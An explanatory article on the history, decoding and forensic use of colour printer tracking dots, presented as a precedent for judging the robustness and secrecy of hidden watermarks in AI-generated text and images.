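# Secret printer tracking dots as a precedent for hidden watermarks in AI output

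## What is a hidden watermark, and what would make one robust?

A hidden watermark is a signal, built into content, that a machine can read but people do not notice. A page from a colour laser printer and a paragraph from a chatbot can each carry one.

Many colour laser printers add a repeating pattern of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimetre across, over the whole printed area of every sheet. These tracking dots, also known as a machine identification code, can encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, so someone who can read them can tie a sheet to one machine.

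The watermark in the chatbot's paragraph is in the choice of words, with nothing added to the text. A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives an example in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" fit, and a random number normally decides between them. In watermarked text, a secret number combined with the previous few words decides instead. The text reads normally, but anyone who has the secret number can check how well the words match the choices it would have produced.

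### The parts of a watermark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures, uses a standard definition of watermarking as hiding a message about a work "within that work itself". A watermark therefore differs from metadata, the descriptive label that travels alongside a file, which a screenshot or a change of file format can strip off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that a watermark in text goes wherever someone pastes the text and may survive some editing.

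A watermark's payload is the information it carries, such as a printer's serial number. Claude's payload indicates only that Claude was probably involved in the writing, and Anthropic states that nothing in the mark identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI output, calls a mark that only signals its own presence "zero-bit" and one that holds a longer message "multi-bit". The reading program may detect a multi-bit mark but misread the serial number, and a single wrong digit points to the wrong machine or to none. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat finding the mark and reading its payload as separate problems.

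A scheme is a method for embedding a mark and reading it back. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the embedding procedure, Watermark, takes a prompt, a key and (for a multi-bit mark) a message, and returns marked content *x*. To read the mark, Detect takes a piece of content and a key and returns true or false. If the mark carries a message, another procedure, Decode, recovers it. The detector is the program that does the reading.

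The key is a secret number without which nobody should be able to read or reproduce the mark. Some schemes use different keys for embedding and detection, but many use the same key for both. A scheme can also have no key. For example, anyone who knows the layout of an ordinary barcode can read or draw one.

A "false" result from the detector is weak evidence about where a text came from. The text may be too short to hold a clear signal, a person may have rewritten it, or another company's model may have generated it with a different key.

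### Three secrets

People who call a watermark "secret" may mean that its existence, its scheme, or its key is secret. Some of these can be public while others stay secret. Anthropic announced that Claude's text would carry a watermark and named the scheme, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024, so only the key remains secret. A manufacturer could instead describe a marking method in a public patent but never tell customers that their machine uses it. That watermark would be covert, meaning that nobody has told users it exists, even if outsiders know the scheme or the key.

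Cryptographers have a long-standing rule that the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) sets out this modern form of the rule, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas adds a more general reading, that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few of them and make them easy to replace.

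The three secrets differ most in how easily they can be replaced. A key is very easy to replace, since it is only a number. But text already in circulation still carries the old mark, so a provider that wants to recognise it must keep accepting the old key, and anyone who has learned that key can keep using it. A scheme is much harder to replace, especially when it is built into machines that people have already bought. The mark's existence cannot be made secret again once the public knows about it.

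In *Watermarking security part I*, Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005) applied Kerckhoffs's principle to watermarks. They wrote that a company may keep its algorithm secret but should not rely on that secrecy, because no one can measure how much protection it gives. An expert assessing a scheme should act as an attacker who already has the algorithm. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the watermark's existence. A company can keep a watermark secret, but the mark is badly designed if it would stop working once a newspaper described it.

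Some schemes, however, are "undetectable" in a technical sense that Zhao and colleagues define: no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish the marked system from an unmarked one, even if it can query both repeatedly and choose each query based on earlier answers. Outputs alone would never reveal such a watermark, so the secrecy of its existence would depend on the key, as Kerckhoffs thought secrecy should. An employee or a court filing could still reveal that the watermark exists.

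The principle also takes for granted that the key stays secret while outsiders watch the system at work. For a watermark this is a serious assumption, because the owner hands out material made with the key all day long. Each printout or AI output that an outsider collects for study is a sample, and samples may leak. Cayre and colleagues measure the leak with Shannon's tools. Write *H(K)* for an outsider's initial uncertainty about the key *K*, and *O* for the samples observed. The uncertainty that remains is

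*H(K | O) = H(K) − I(K; O)*,

where *I(K; O)* is the information that the samples give about the key. If that term is zero however many samples the outsider gathers, the scheme is perfectly secure. Otherwise its security level is the number of samples needed to work out the key, or to estimate it accurately enough.

The worst case is a static mark, one whose pattern is the same or nearly the same in every output. Averaging many outputs can then separate the mark from the content, because only the content varies much. In the model that Cayre and colleagues analyse, where the same signal is added to many independent works, the smallest achievable squared error in an estimate of the signal is inversely proportional to the number of samples. With a hundred samples, that minimum error is a hundredth of what it is with one.

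### Four tests

Engineers mostly use "robust" in a narrow sense. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) uses it only for survival under limited distortion and calls protection against forgery "security". The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes robustness and security as "close yet different concepts". The narrow sense is not enough for a mark meant to serve as evidence, because a code that survives every photocopier is little use in an investigation if anybody can fake it. It therefore makes sense to ask four questions about a mark and answer each one separately.

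**Does it survive ordinary handling?** People crop pictures, compress them, take screenshots and scan printouts without a thought for any watermark. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, who drew up the European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a set of commitments for companies that must mark AI output under EU law, list all of these as typical processing that a mark should withstand. Zhao and colleagues give the idea a precise form. They call any process that alters content a channel, *E*, and count a detector as robust to that channel if

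*Pr[Detect(E(x)) = false] ≤ ε*

for some small ε, provided that the content left enough freedom to hold a mark in the first place. (If a question has a single correct answer, there is no choice of words in which to hide anything.) The definition always names a channel, because no mark can survive all of them. Consider a channel that throws the input away and returns a page of Shakespeare. A detector that still answered "true" would be a detector that flags Shakespeare.

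**Does it survive deliberate removal?** Deliberate removal means changing the content so that the detector no longer finds the mark. One method is masking, in which someone adds further marks until the original code is unreadable. Intention does not clearly separate removal from ordinary handling. Cayre and colleagues observe that someone may compress an image to get rid of a watermark or just to save space, and the resulting image is the same. The EU code classes paraphrasing and round-trip translation as typical processing, though a person who wanted to remove a text watermark might well try either. Removal differs from ordinary handling mainly because the remover can tailor the change to what they know. They may know that a mark exists or how the scheme works, or they may have a detector on which to test successive versions. An unchanged mark can therefore resist removal for years and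 then fail once people learn more about it or get access to a detector.

A watermark that is easy to remove can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues note that most users will probably never try to remove one, and that for some purposes nobody has a reason to. For example, a company that wants to keep AI-generated pictures out of its training data can use a fragile watermark, because the people who posted the pictures lose nothing if the company leaves those pictures out.

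**Does it resist forgery?** A forger places a valid-looking watermark on content that the marked system did not produce. Zhao and colleagues call a watermark unforgeable if no efficient attacker without the embedding key can produce something new that passes as genuine, even after requesting any number of outputs. A forger doesn't always need the key, or even a good estimate of it. Cayre and colleagues describe the "copy attack", in which the attacker copies a watermark from one piece of content into another. A forgery harms whoever the mark points to, and the harm is greater when people trust the mark more.

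**Is the false positive rate low enough?** A false positive occurs when a detector reports a watermark in content that has none. Zhao and colleagues require that, for any fixed piece of content, the chance that a randomly drawn key produces a false positive be at most some small number. This is stricter than limiting the average rate over typical text, which a detector could satisfy while flagging one group of writers far more often than others. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* stresses that platforms may run detectors over millions of items, so the rate must be very small. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, checking ten million unmarked pictures produces ten thousand wrong reports. A low rate of these accidental errors does not show that the watermark can resist deliberate forgery.

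A toy text watermark shows the tradeoff between robustness to editing and a low false positive rate. Suppose a paragraph has twenty places where either of two words would do, and a key determines which word is used at each place. A marked paragraph matches the key at all twenty places, while an unmarked one matches at each place with probability one half. If the detector flags paragraphs with eighteen or more matches, it wrongly flags about one unmarked paragraph in 5,000. But if an editor who isn't trying to remove the watermark swaps five of the twenty words for their alternatives, only fifteen matches remain and the detector misses the mark. Lowering the threshold to fifteen would catch the edited paragraph, but the detector would then wrongly flag about one unmarked paragraph in 48.

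A longer text eases that conflict. With two hundred places and the same threshold of three quarters, fewer than one unmarked text in a billion would reach that threshold by chance.

Length does not prevent forgery. If someone inserts a "not" into the most important sentence of the original marked paragraph and leaves the twenty words alone, the detector still returns "true", even though the paragraph now makes a claim that the chatbot never wrote. The mark fails the forgery test because it passes the handling test, and Zhao and colleagues regard the two as fundamentally incompatible as long as one detector has to serve both purposes. They propose reading the same mark with two programs. A tolerant one checks whether the text probably came from the model, and a strict one, which accepts only exact matches with real outputs, is used when somebody wants to attribute a statement to the model's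 owner.

So whether a watermark "works" or has been "broken" depends on which test is applied. A mark that outsiders have decoded may still survive photocopying or pasting, and may still identify people who don't know it is there. But it may become useless against people who do know, or as evidence against someone who says the mark was planted. Printers provide a long record of what happens to a hidden mark under outside scrutiny, and the makers of AI systems are now putting hidden marks into text and images. For both, the useful question is which of the four tests a mark still passes after outsiders have collected samples, decoded it and learned to mask it.

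## How did colour printers come to mark every page in secret?

At the start of the 1990s, colour copiers were becoming good enough to copy banknotes, which worried central banks. Colour printing had mostly been done by professional firms, but now an ordinary office could do it. In January 1993 the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of large industrial economies, set up Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2) together with European banknote printers and Australia. The group was to make it harder to counterfeit money with a colour copier, or with a scanner linked to a personal computer. Much of the evidence on how tracking dots became standard comes from the group's letters and minutes, which the US government released in 2008.

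### The "voluntary" arrangement

In July 1995 the chairman of the group's steering committee, A. Armand of the Banque de France, reported on its progress to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Most of the measures Armand (1995) described were meant to stop copiers from copying money. In one system, the copier would recognise a "common mark" in the banknote's design. In another, it would use microwaves to detect special fibres in the paper. Armand covered tracing in one short paragraph. The Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members then made all the world's colour copiers, had "voluntarily developed" an "already operational" system that let law enforcement agencies trace a forged note to the specific machine that made it.

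Armand did not mention yellow dots. The link to them comes from later papers, where the same tracing system includes software for reading a machine's code from a scanned page.

In *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based almost entirely on government documents, the blogger ohuiginn thinks that manufacturers added the dots voluntarily to avoid being forced to. Peter Crean, a retired senior research fellow at Xerox, gave a similar account in Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017). He said that some countries would have refused to import colour printers without some assurance that they could track down counterfeiters, and that the United States might have tried to block Xerox's own machines, which came from Japan.

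The official papers support this only in part. Armand's committee did ask a group of experts to explore the legal side of banning imports of copiers without "adequate anti-counterfeiting systems". But the tracing system was already running by then, and the committee's dispute with the JBMA was about the microwave fibres. That threat cannot have led to the dots, though an earlier, unwritten one may have.

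The industry also paid for the tracing system. The JBMA had covered the full cost until June 1998, according to the minutes of an SSG-2 meeting in Stockholm that month, which the Bank for International Settlements (1998) circulated. It was now asking the central banks for 500,000 yen, about $3,500 at the time, towards a software upgrade. At the same meeting, the group provisionally budgeted far more, $1.5 million, for research on a digital watermark that would let computers recognise banknotes.

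### Who could read the code

The software was called BITMAP, and ohuiginn describes how investigators used it. Each year the manufacturers sent their codes to the JBMA, which compiled them for the authorities. An investigator scanned the suspect note using a standard PC and a scanner, and BITMAP identified the company that had made the machine, but apparently nothing more. To find the individual machine, the investigator had to ask the manufacturer, and BITMAP came with a list of contacts, one for each company.

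Some manufacturers were slow to help. SSG-2 asked its delegates in Stockholm to report quickly any trouble getting information from individual companies, and ohuiginn quotes an instruction that the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, should bring the JBMA any complaints about slow replies. Users were still satisfied overall. Robert Stone of the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the country's banknotes, summed up two years of the group's work for the same meeting in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* (1998). He called the tracing system a success with "a number of Police Forces around the world" and added that manufacturers would go on identifying specific copiers at no extra charge.

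By ohuiginn's count, some 23 countries were receiving BITMAP by 1998, still on floppy disks. The *Distribution list of the Tracing System* shows that between May and September of that year, version 4.11-1 went to central banks, including those of Germany, Switzerland and Mexico, and to police forces, including Morocco's Royal Gendarmerie and the Korean National Police Agency. The list includes Morocco, South Korea, Mexico, Latvia and Cyprus, none of which were among the 21 countries that had sent people to Stockholm. Knowledge of the dots had therefore spread well beyond the group that discussed them, but most people who owned the machines still didn't know about them.

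### Two starting dates

Accounts of the dots disagree about when they began. Crean put the start in the mid-1980s, while ohuiginn puts it in 1993.

Both can be right, because they refer to different things. Crean was talking about a technique that one company used. Fuji Xerox, a joint venture that made most of Xerox's machines, began adding codes when Japan had a serious counterfeiting problem, and Xerox "went along with it", he told Quartz, "because the machines came with it". Other manufacturers then devised their own variants. The 1993 date refers to the common arrangement, with its yearly lists, shared software and named contacts, none of which a single company needs to mark its own copiers. Once several companies use different codes, an investigator holding a forged note has to find out whose code it carries, and BITMAP solved that problem.

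Neither date is firm. Crean was recalling events from some thirty years earlier. SSG-2 was founded in 1993, but ohuiginn writes only that the system "seems" to have come into operation then. Other accounts suggest an early origin but don't settle the date. Canton (2008), in *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers*, a newspaper column that a Federal Reserve employee sent to colleagues, dated the technology to "nearly 20 years ago", or the end of the 1980s. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a hackers' camp in Germany that the Secret Service might have negotiated the practice privately as early as that decade (Schoen, 2007, *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*). The papers show that a system was working by July 1995, when Armand described it. Most likely, one manufacturer marked its pages in the 1980s, and the industry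 and the central banks had a joint tracing service from about 1993.

### From banknotes to other documents

The dots were on every colour page, so only the policies of police forces and manufacturers limited tracing to counterfeiting. Crean told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that Xerox considered each Secret Service request separately and identified machines only for suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. This was Xerox's own practice, and no law required the company to follow it.

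The service grew in Europe. Official papers quoted by ohuiginn show that Europol, the European Union's police agency, was working in 2000 on a "bitmap register" of counterfeit money from traceable colour copiers. In 2003 the Council of the European Union, where the member states' ministers meet, agreed to fund a "BITMAP intelligence centre" at Europol. Its database was to hold decoded codes and investigative data, including personal data on people and companies. The ministers may not have understood what they were funding, because the Council paper described the technique as identifying "offset processes". That term refers to printing from plates on a press and doesn't reveal that office copiers put a code on every page.

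By 2009 Europol was offering "in-house decoding", so the police no longer relied on manufacturers to read all of the dots. It also offered training, and its instructors helped teach the Russian police. Czech police experts named Ukraine and Turkey among the countries that asked for Europol's help most often.

According to the blogger ohuiginn, by 2007 Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. This claim deserves some caution because it rests on one blogger's reading of a paper. ohuiginn reproduces official wording for 2000, 2003 and 2009, but for 2007 gives only the comparison, without figures or a quotation. "Documents" could also mean either forged passports and permits, which are similar to forged money, or anything printed in colour. Tracing had certainly moved beyond banknotes by then, because Dutch police had already used it on train tickets.

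### How the secret came out

In the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000), the heads of the Group of Ten central banks publicly backed SSG-2's work against counterfeiting with personal computers and called on industry to support it. They did not mention that colour copiers already marked their pages. Rumours about hidden codes had circulated online for some time before the Dutch site Webwereld got the police to confirm them in October 2004.

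*Police can now trace printed materials* (John, 2005), a post on the activist news site Indymedia, gives the details of the Dutch report. "We are familiar with this research method," said Ed Kraszewski, a spokesman for the national police agency, adding that it had worked in the past. Anonymous sources described a current case in which the railway police were looking for a gang that might be forging tickets on a large scale. Two officers had visited a distributor with a number they had apparently found on the fake tickets. They knew exactly which printer they were after and wanted the buyer's name. The distributor's records showed only which batch the printer had arrived in, and that batch contained about a hundred printers.

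In this case, the code identified the machine, but linking it to a person depended on the sales records of a company that had probably never heard of the dots. Better records would have helped. When OUT-LAW (2005), a British legal news service, asked the online retailer dabs.com about the codes, a spokesperson had not known that printers marked their pages but said that the company tracked its stock by serial number and could trace a delivery address if required.

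Within days, on 27 October, Dutch members of parliament demanded that the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, publish a list of the manufacturers involved and explain why they kept the feature secret, according to EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004). In Germany, the jury of the BigBrotherAwards, an annual prize for invasions of privacy, gave Canon its technology award for putting a hidden device number on all colour copies.

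The magazine PC World brought the story to a wider public on 22 November. According to EFF's summary, the article reported that several companies "quietly encode" serial numbers on every page from their colour laser printers and copiers, and that they had developed the marking at the Secret Service's request. Its source was Crean, and Xerox's publicity department had arranged the interview to show off the company's science. Crean told Quartz that a publicity officer had sat across the desk, "nodding at everything I said". He had talked about the codes in public before, with little reaction. This time privacy groups protested, and Xerox told its sales staff to send all questions about the dots to headquarters.

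Xerox never kept the dots completely secret. Crean recalled that its salespeople were not to mention them but could confirm the "security feature" if a customer asked. Schoen found a German Xerox note stating that the DocuColor 5252 had a "forgery-proof" marking system, as "numerous governments" demanded. A German Xerox brochure for the DocuColor 6060 told buyers that each copy carried a mark, invisible under normal conditions, that could be used to identify the printing system if necessary. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* also cites manufacturers' statements for thirteen Toshiba models.

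Other companies were vaguer. Canon said all its colour machines had "anti-counterfeit detection technology", which suggests recognising banknotes more than marking every page. Epson told OUT-LAW it could not comment on the exact measures because of "the sensitive nature of this issue". A careful reader of Xerox's German brochures could have known about the mark, but for most owners it was a covert watermark.

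Officials and companies had still made only partial admissions when EFF announced in October 2005 that it had decoded the dots of one Xerox line. According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the Secret Service acknowledged a deal with selected manufacturers. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code, OUT-LAW reported. That is hard to believe, because the distribution list shows that by 1998 police forces and central banks on several continents had software for recognising the marks.

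Xerox's note referred to a "demand" from numerous governments, but Quartz found no US law or regulation that required manufacturers to add the codes. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (Schneier, 2014) reports the same finding and adds that no law stopped manufacturers from dropping the codes or letting customers opt out. There was also no specific limit on how the codes could be used. EFF warned in 2005 that American officials could trace a political leaflet to the printer that produced it without a court order or any notice to the person who printed it. European law offered more possible protection. Canton quoted Franco Frattini, then the EU's justice commissioner, as saying that where the marks made individuals identifiable, processing them "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights".

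EFF sought the full story through freedom of information requests to ten federal agencies. It asked the Secret Service in 2005, and two years later Schoen reported that the answer was about two years past its legal deadline. In December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released the papers from which most of this history comes. Some years later the Secret Service answered another request by naming printer companies that had cooperated, according to Dave_Minsky, in *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, a post on the technology site Slashdot.

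The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* has 25 entries for the 2008 release. Many are about banknote recognition, and none is an agreement on tracing. But Stone mentioned a signed memorandum of understanding between SSG-2 and the JBMA for the common mark. The tracing arrangement may never have had such a document, or another agency may hold it. EFF wrote in 2015 that the papers suggested a secret agreement between governments and all major manufacturers of colour laser printers, but that it still did not know whether this was correct.

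## How did outsiders find and decode the dots?

EFF began studying the dots after the PC World article of November 2004. Schoen (2007) wrote in *Decoding laser printer tracking dots* that people in the imaging industry had known about the marks for decades, and that EFF was "simply the first organization" to begin a reasonably detailed public study. In early 2005 the public knew about the hidden serial numbers but could not read them. EFF had neither the manufacturers' documents nor the printers' internal software, so it tried to learn the code from printed pages.

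### Pages from strangers

EFF asked the public to print eight test sheets on any colour laser printer or copier they could use and post them to San Francisco. EFF's *Investigating Machine Identification Code Technology in Color Laser Printers* told senders to use ordinary paper, print the sheets in order and keep each machine's sheets separate. It also asked them to enclose a configuration page, on which a printer lists its own details, or at least to note the manufacturer, the model and, if possible, the serial number. These details made the sheets far more useful, because a code is much easier to break when you already know part of the message, and EFF had good reason to expect each machine's serial number to be somewhere in its dots.

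EFF received several hundred sets from about 100 printer models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The senders EFF later thanked included orchestras, public schools, physics laboratories and ice cream parlours in about a dozen countries.

The team then had to make the dots visible. Yellow toner absorbs blue light and reflects the other colours, so in ordinary light a yellow dot looks almost the same as the white paper around it. Under pure blue light, the dot reflects almost nothing and appears black. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* shows the difference in photographs of pages from a Xerox DocuColor 12. In white light, the dots are very hard to see at ten times magnification. At sixty times they are obvious, but only a few fit into the picture. In blue light, the whole pattern stands out at ten times magnification.

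Outsiders examined the dots with a $60 children's microscope and a small blue LED torch. Andrew Huang, who wrote a book on hacking the Xbox, also modified a scanner to shine extra blue light on the page. This turned out to be unnecessary. Schoen told the hackers' camp in 2007 that an ordinary colour scanner already records blue separately, so anyone can scan a page at 600 dots per inch and discard the red and green. Arora, Sarin and Puri (2025) still used scans at that resolution to look for codes on Xerox and HP pages.

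Reporters from Tom's Hardware tried the blue light themselves. They made two copies on a DocuColor 12 at a Kinko's copy shop and bought a keychain torch. They saw the dots only after turning off the fluorescent lights in their office. The dots looked like stray toner, except that they formed a regular pattern.

A speck could also be a flaw in the paper. To rule that out, staff at a shop in Leipzig who publish their research as dys2p marked a spot on a blank sheet, examined it under a pocket microscope, printed on the sheet and examined the spot again. Yellow dots had appeared after printing in colour, but not after printing in black only (dys2p, *Revealing Traces in printouts and scans*, 2022).

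### Finding out which dots meant what

At first the EFF team compared the printouts by eye. Two volunteers, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen, then began copying the dots into text files, which made the patterns easier to compare. They worked with Schoen and a summer intern, Robert Lee.

The most useful experiment was to print the same page repeatedly on the same printer, so that neither the machine nor the document could explain any change in the dots. Schoen noticed that the rightmost part of the grid never changed, while other parts would "incrementally change" from one page to the next. The obvious explanation was that the fixed part identified the machine and the changing part recorded the time. A number that goes up by one each minute and returns to zero after 59 is almost certainly the minute, and the team could check the fixed part against the serial numbers that senders had supplied.

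Schoen had expected the dots to hold only a serial number and a model number, as PC World had reported, but they also held the date and time, accurate to the minute. He told Tom's Hardware that, given two pages, he could determine whether they came from the same printer and which one was printed first.

Schoen said the whole investigation cost less than $1,000 and that the team took about a week to solve the puzzle once the printouts had arrived. Those figures leave out the printing and postage, which strangers paid for, and much of the analysis, which volunteers did. They also don't reflect the full wait for a result, which EFF announced almost a year after the PC World article. Even so, decoding the dots was inexpensive, although Xerox had suggested that only the Secret Service could read them.

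### The DocuColor code

Xerox's DocuColor machines print a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. Each of its 120 positions either has a dot or is empty. The grid repeats across the page, with each copy slightly offset from its neighbours so that a reader can see where one ends and the next begins.

The top row and the leftmost column are for checking. Each of the other 14 columns holds data in seven positions, which are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom. A column's value is the sum of the positions that have dots, so it can be any number from 0 to 127.

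Four columns hold the printer's serial number, and five more hold the year, month, day, hour and minute, one column each. EFF never worked out what another column means. The remaining four are typically unused, though this varies a little between models.

The serial number is a decimal number, with two digits to a column. EFF numbered the columns from left to right but found that the machine's data runs from right to left, so the serial number begins in column 14 and ends in column 11. Its position explains why Schoen saw no change at the right of the grid. Some machines have a six-digit serial number and may need only three columns.

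EFF's own example is the serial number 00654321. Split into pairs, it becomes 00, 65, 43 and 21, which go into columns 14, 13, 12 and 11. On the page, that part of the grid looks like this:

| Row | Column 11 | Column 12 | Column 13 | Column 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | | ● | ● | ● |
| 64 | | | ● | |
| 32 | | ● | | |
| 16 | ● | | | |
| 8 | | ● | | |
| 4 | ● | | | |
| 2 | | ● | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | ● | |
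| **Value** | **21** | **43** | **65** | **00** |

The parity dots in the top row help a reader catch mistakes. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the machine adds a dot at the top of any column that would otherwise have an even number. Column 13 holds 65 (64 + 1), which takes two dots, so the machine adds a parity dot. Column 11 holds 21 (16 + 4 + 1), which already takes three dots, so its parity position stays empty. Column 14 has no data dots, so it also gets a parity dot.

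The leftmost column does the same job for the rows, so every row except the top one must also contain an odd number of dots. Together, the two checks can locate a single mistake. If a reader misses the dot worth 64 in column 13, perhaps because a printed letter covers it, the column seems to hold 1 instead of 65. The serial number then reads 00014321, which would point to a different machine. But column 13 and the row for 64 now both have an even number of dots, so the mistake must be where they cross. If two dots in the same column are wrong, the column passes its check and two rows fail, so the reader knows there is an error but not which column to correct. The reader can then check another copy of the grid. A printer's code appears about 150 times on an A4 sheet, according to ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*, so even a scrap of paper may be enough.

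### A code without a key

Decoding this layout requires no key, because the values are plain numbers in fixed places and the parity dots follow a rule that anyone can apply. Once EFF published the layout and a web page that decoded any grid a visitor typed in, anyone could read the dots on DocuColor pages. The source code was also free to download.

Anyone who knows the layout can choose a serial number, date and time, work out the parity dots, and produce a grid that passes every check. The parity dots protect only against misreading, which undercuts Xerox's description of the marking as "forgery-proof". The only place left for a secret check value is the column that EFF could not interpret. That column has 128 possible values, so a forger who picked one at random would have a 1 in 128 chance of being right.

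The code's only protection was the kind of secrecy that Kerckhoffs warned against, and once it was gone Xerox had no key to change.

Publishing the code also let outsiders link serial numbers to places without any sales records, which weakened the manufacturers' control over what the numbers revealed. At the 2007 camp, Schoen showed pages from two Kinko's branches in San Francisco, whose machines had the serial numbers 620350 and 685956. Anyone could list the serial numbers for a whole town by buying one colour copy in each shop, and then tell which shop had printed a leaflet. An investigator can narrow the search further by checking the date and time against credit card payments or camera recordings.

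### Matching pages without reading them

Investigators can trace a page without decoding its dots. Schoen distinguished "decoding", working out what the dots encode, from "matching", checking whether two pages carry the same pattern. Someone with access to a suspect's printer can print a fresh page and compare it with the document. This is especially easy with printers that don't record the date and time, because many of them put exactly the same pattern on every page for as long as they work, and an investigator only has to recognise it.

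Forensic document examiners were sorting the codes by appearance before the public had heard of them. In 2001 one examiner, Janis Tweedy, published a method that distinguished 13 classes of code, mainly by the distance between repetitions of the pattern. Van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel automated her method in *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification* (2010).

The program takes the blue part of a scan and removes everything larger than a tracking dot, as well as the clusters of fine dots that printers use to mix colours. It then picks a small group of the remaining dots at random and searches the page for the same arrangement elsewhere. If the dots belong to a repeating code, the distances between the matches will be multiples of one basic distance. A single random group may contain only stray specks, so the program tries many and charts all the distances it finds. The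 gap between the chart's regular peaks is the spacing of the code. The program then checks whether that spacing matches one of ten known values, from 0.16 to 1.28 inches, without having to decode the dots.

The researchers tested the method on 67 of the pages that EFF's supporters had sent in. It found the correct vertical spacing on 61, or 91%, and both the vertical and the horizontal spacing on 57. Some failures came from worn printers that had scattered specks of toner that looked just like tracking dots. Other printers seemed to put the code only near printed areas, which left too few dots to work with.

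Dot spacing roughly identifies a manufacturer, so an examiner can rule out a suspect's printer if its spacing differs from the document's. If the spacings match, the document could still have come from thousands of other machines. Van Beusekom and colleagues also suggested that a company that receives many invoices from the same supplier could check whether one came from a different class of printer, which might mean that it is fake.

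To identify a single machine, a program has to compare the patterns themselves. *Automatic authentication of color laser print-outs using machine identification codes* (Van Beusekom, Shafait and Breuel, 2013) added this step and published 1,264 images from 132 printers. Its program was right 91.3% of the time when judging whether two pages came from the same printer, and 98.3% of the time when decoding patterns. Decoding may have scored higher because researchers can only score it on codes that somebody already understands, and these may well be the more regular ones. An error rate of about 9% is acceptable for sorting invoices but too high for a court to rely on the comparison alone, though a human examiner could check the dots again.

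### The Dresden survey

In 2018 computer scientists at the Technical University of Dresden published a broader study of 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers (TU Dresden, *Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018). Part of the sample came from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, where van Beusekom had worked. If the group used all of the collection published in 2013, it added only 22 prints and nine printers, and most of the survey describes machines that were already several years old.

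The group found four patterns, but press reports differed on how many were new. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) reported "four previously undiscovered patterns", with 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. Moody, in *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots*, gave the same four sizes but wrote that only one pattern was previously unknown. The university's press release mentioned unknown "pattern types", in the plural.

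Moody was right. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) reports "a new tracking dot pattern" in its abstract, in the singular. The sizes also count against The Register's version. A DocuColor grid has 98 data positions (14 columns of seven), so the largest of the four is almost certainly the code that EFF published in 2005.

Moody also reported that the group could extract the manufacturer and serial number, enough to identify a machine, from all four patterns, and the date and time for some printers. In the abstract, the researchers claim only to have "decoded pattern information", not to have understood every dot or to be able to read every code in use. Deda, the program they released, can decode only some of the patterns it finds. The study's main advance was automation. A person with a scanner and deda no longer had to copy dots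 by hand, and could also use the program to mask them.

### What nobody has read

EFF made slower progress on other manufacturers' codes than on Xerox's. By 2007 it could also read Dell's, which was the DocuColor code rotated by 90 degrees. Schoen suspected that companies supplying imaging parts to several brands had designed some of the codes. Epson and Konica Minolta shared a code that stored information in each dot's position within a rectangle of two by three positions. A volunteer known only as "P" had partly decoded its date and time, but not the serial number. EFF understood the structure of Hewlett-Packard's code but not its contents. Canon's looked "highly chaotic", but it repeated.

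One Canon code had still not been decoded fifteen years later. The Leipzig shop's machine, a Canon imageRUNNER, printed 18 dots in a slanted shape, which dys2p estimated to lie on a grid of 16 by 32 positions. That grid matches none of the four sizes in the Dresden survey. The pattern stayed the same regardless of the time, date or document, so dys2p thought it probably encoded the serial number. ScienceBlogs published the pattern as a puzzle for readers, along with the serial numbers of the machine and five others of the same model.

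This code has probably lasted longer partly because each machine's dots never change. With each new page from a DocuColor, the EFF team could see how the dots changed with the time of printing. The Canon prints the same 18 dots on every page, so each machine gives an outsider only one example. To see how the dots change with the serial number, a researcher needs pages from many machines with known serial numbers. However, the fixed pattern makes it easy to match pages from the same machine.

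Some printers add no dots that anyone has seen. EFF's list of printers gives "no" for all fourteen Oki models and all four Samsung models on it. The Register reported that in the Dresden survey, printers made by Brother, Samsung and Tektronix seemed to carry no codes. But EFF's list records dots on two Brother models, one of which EFF tested itself, so it is risky to choose a printer based on that report.

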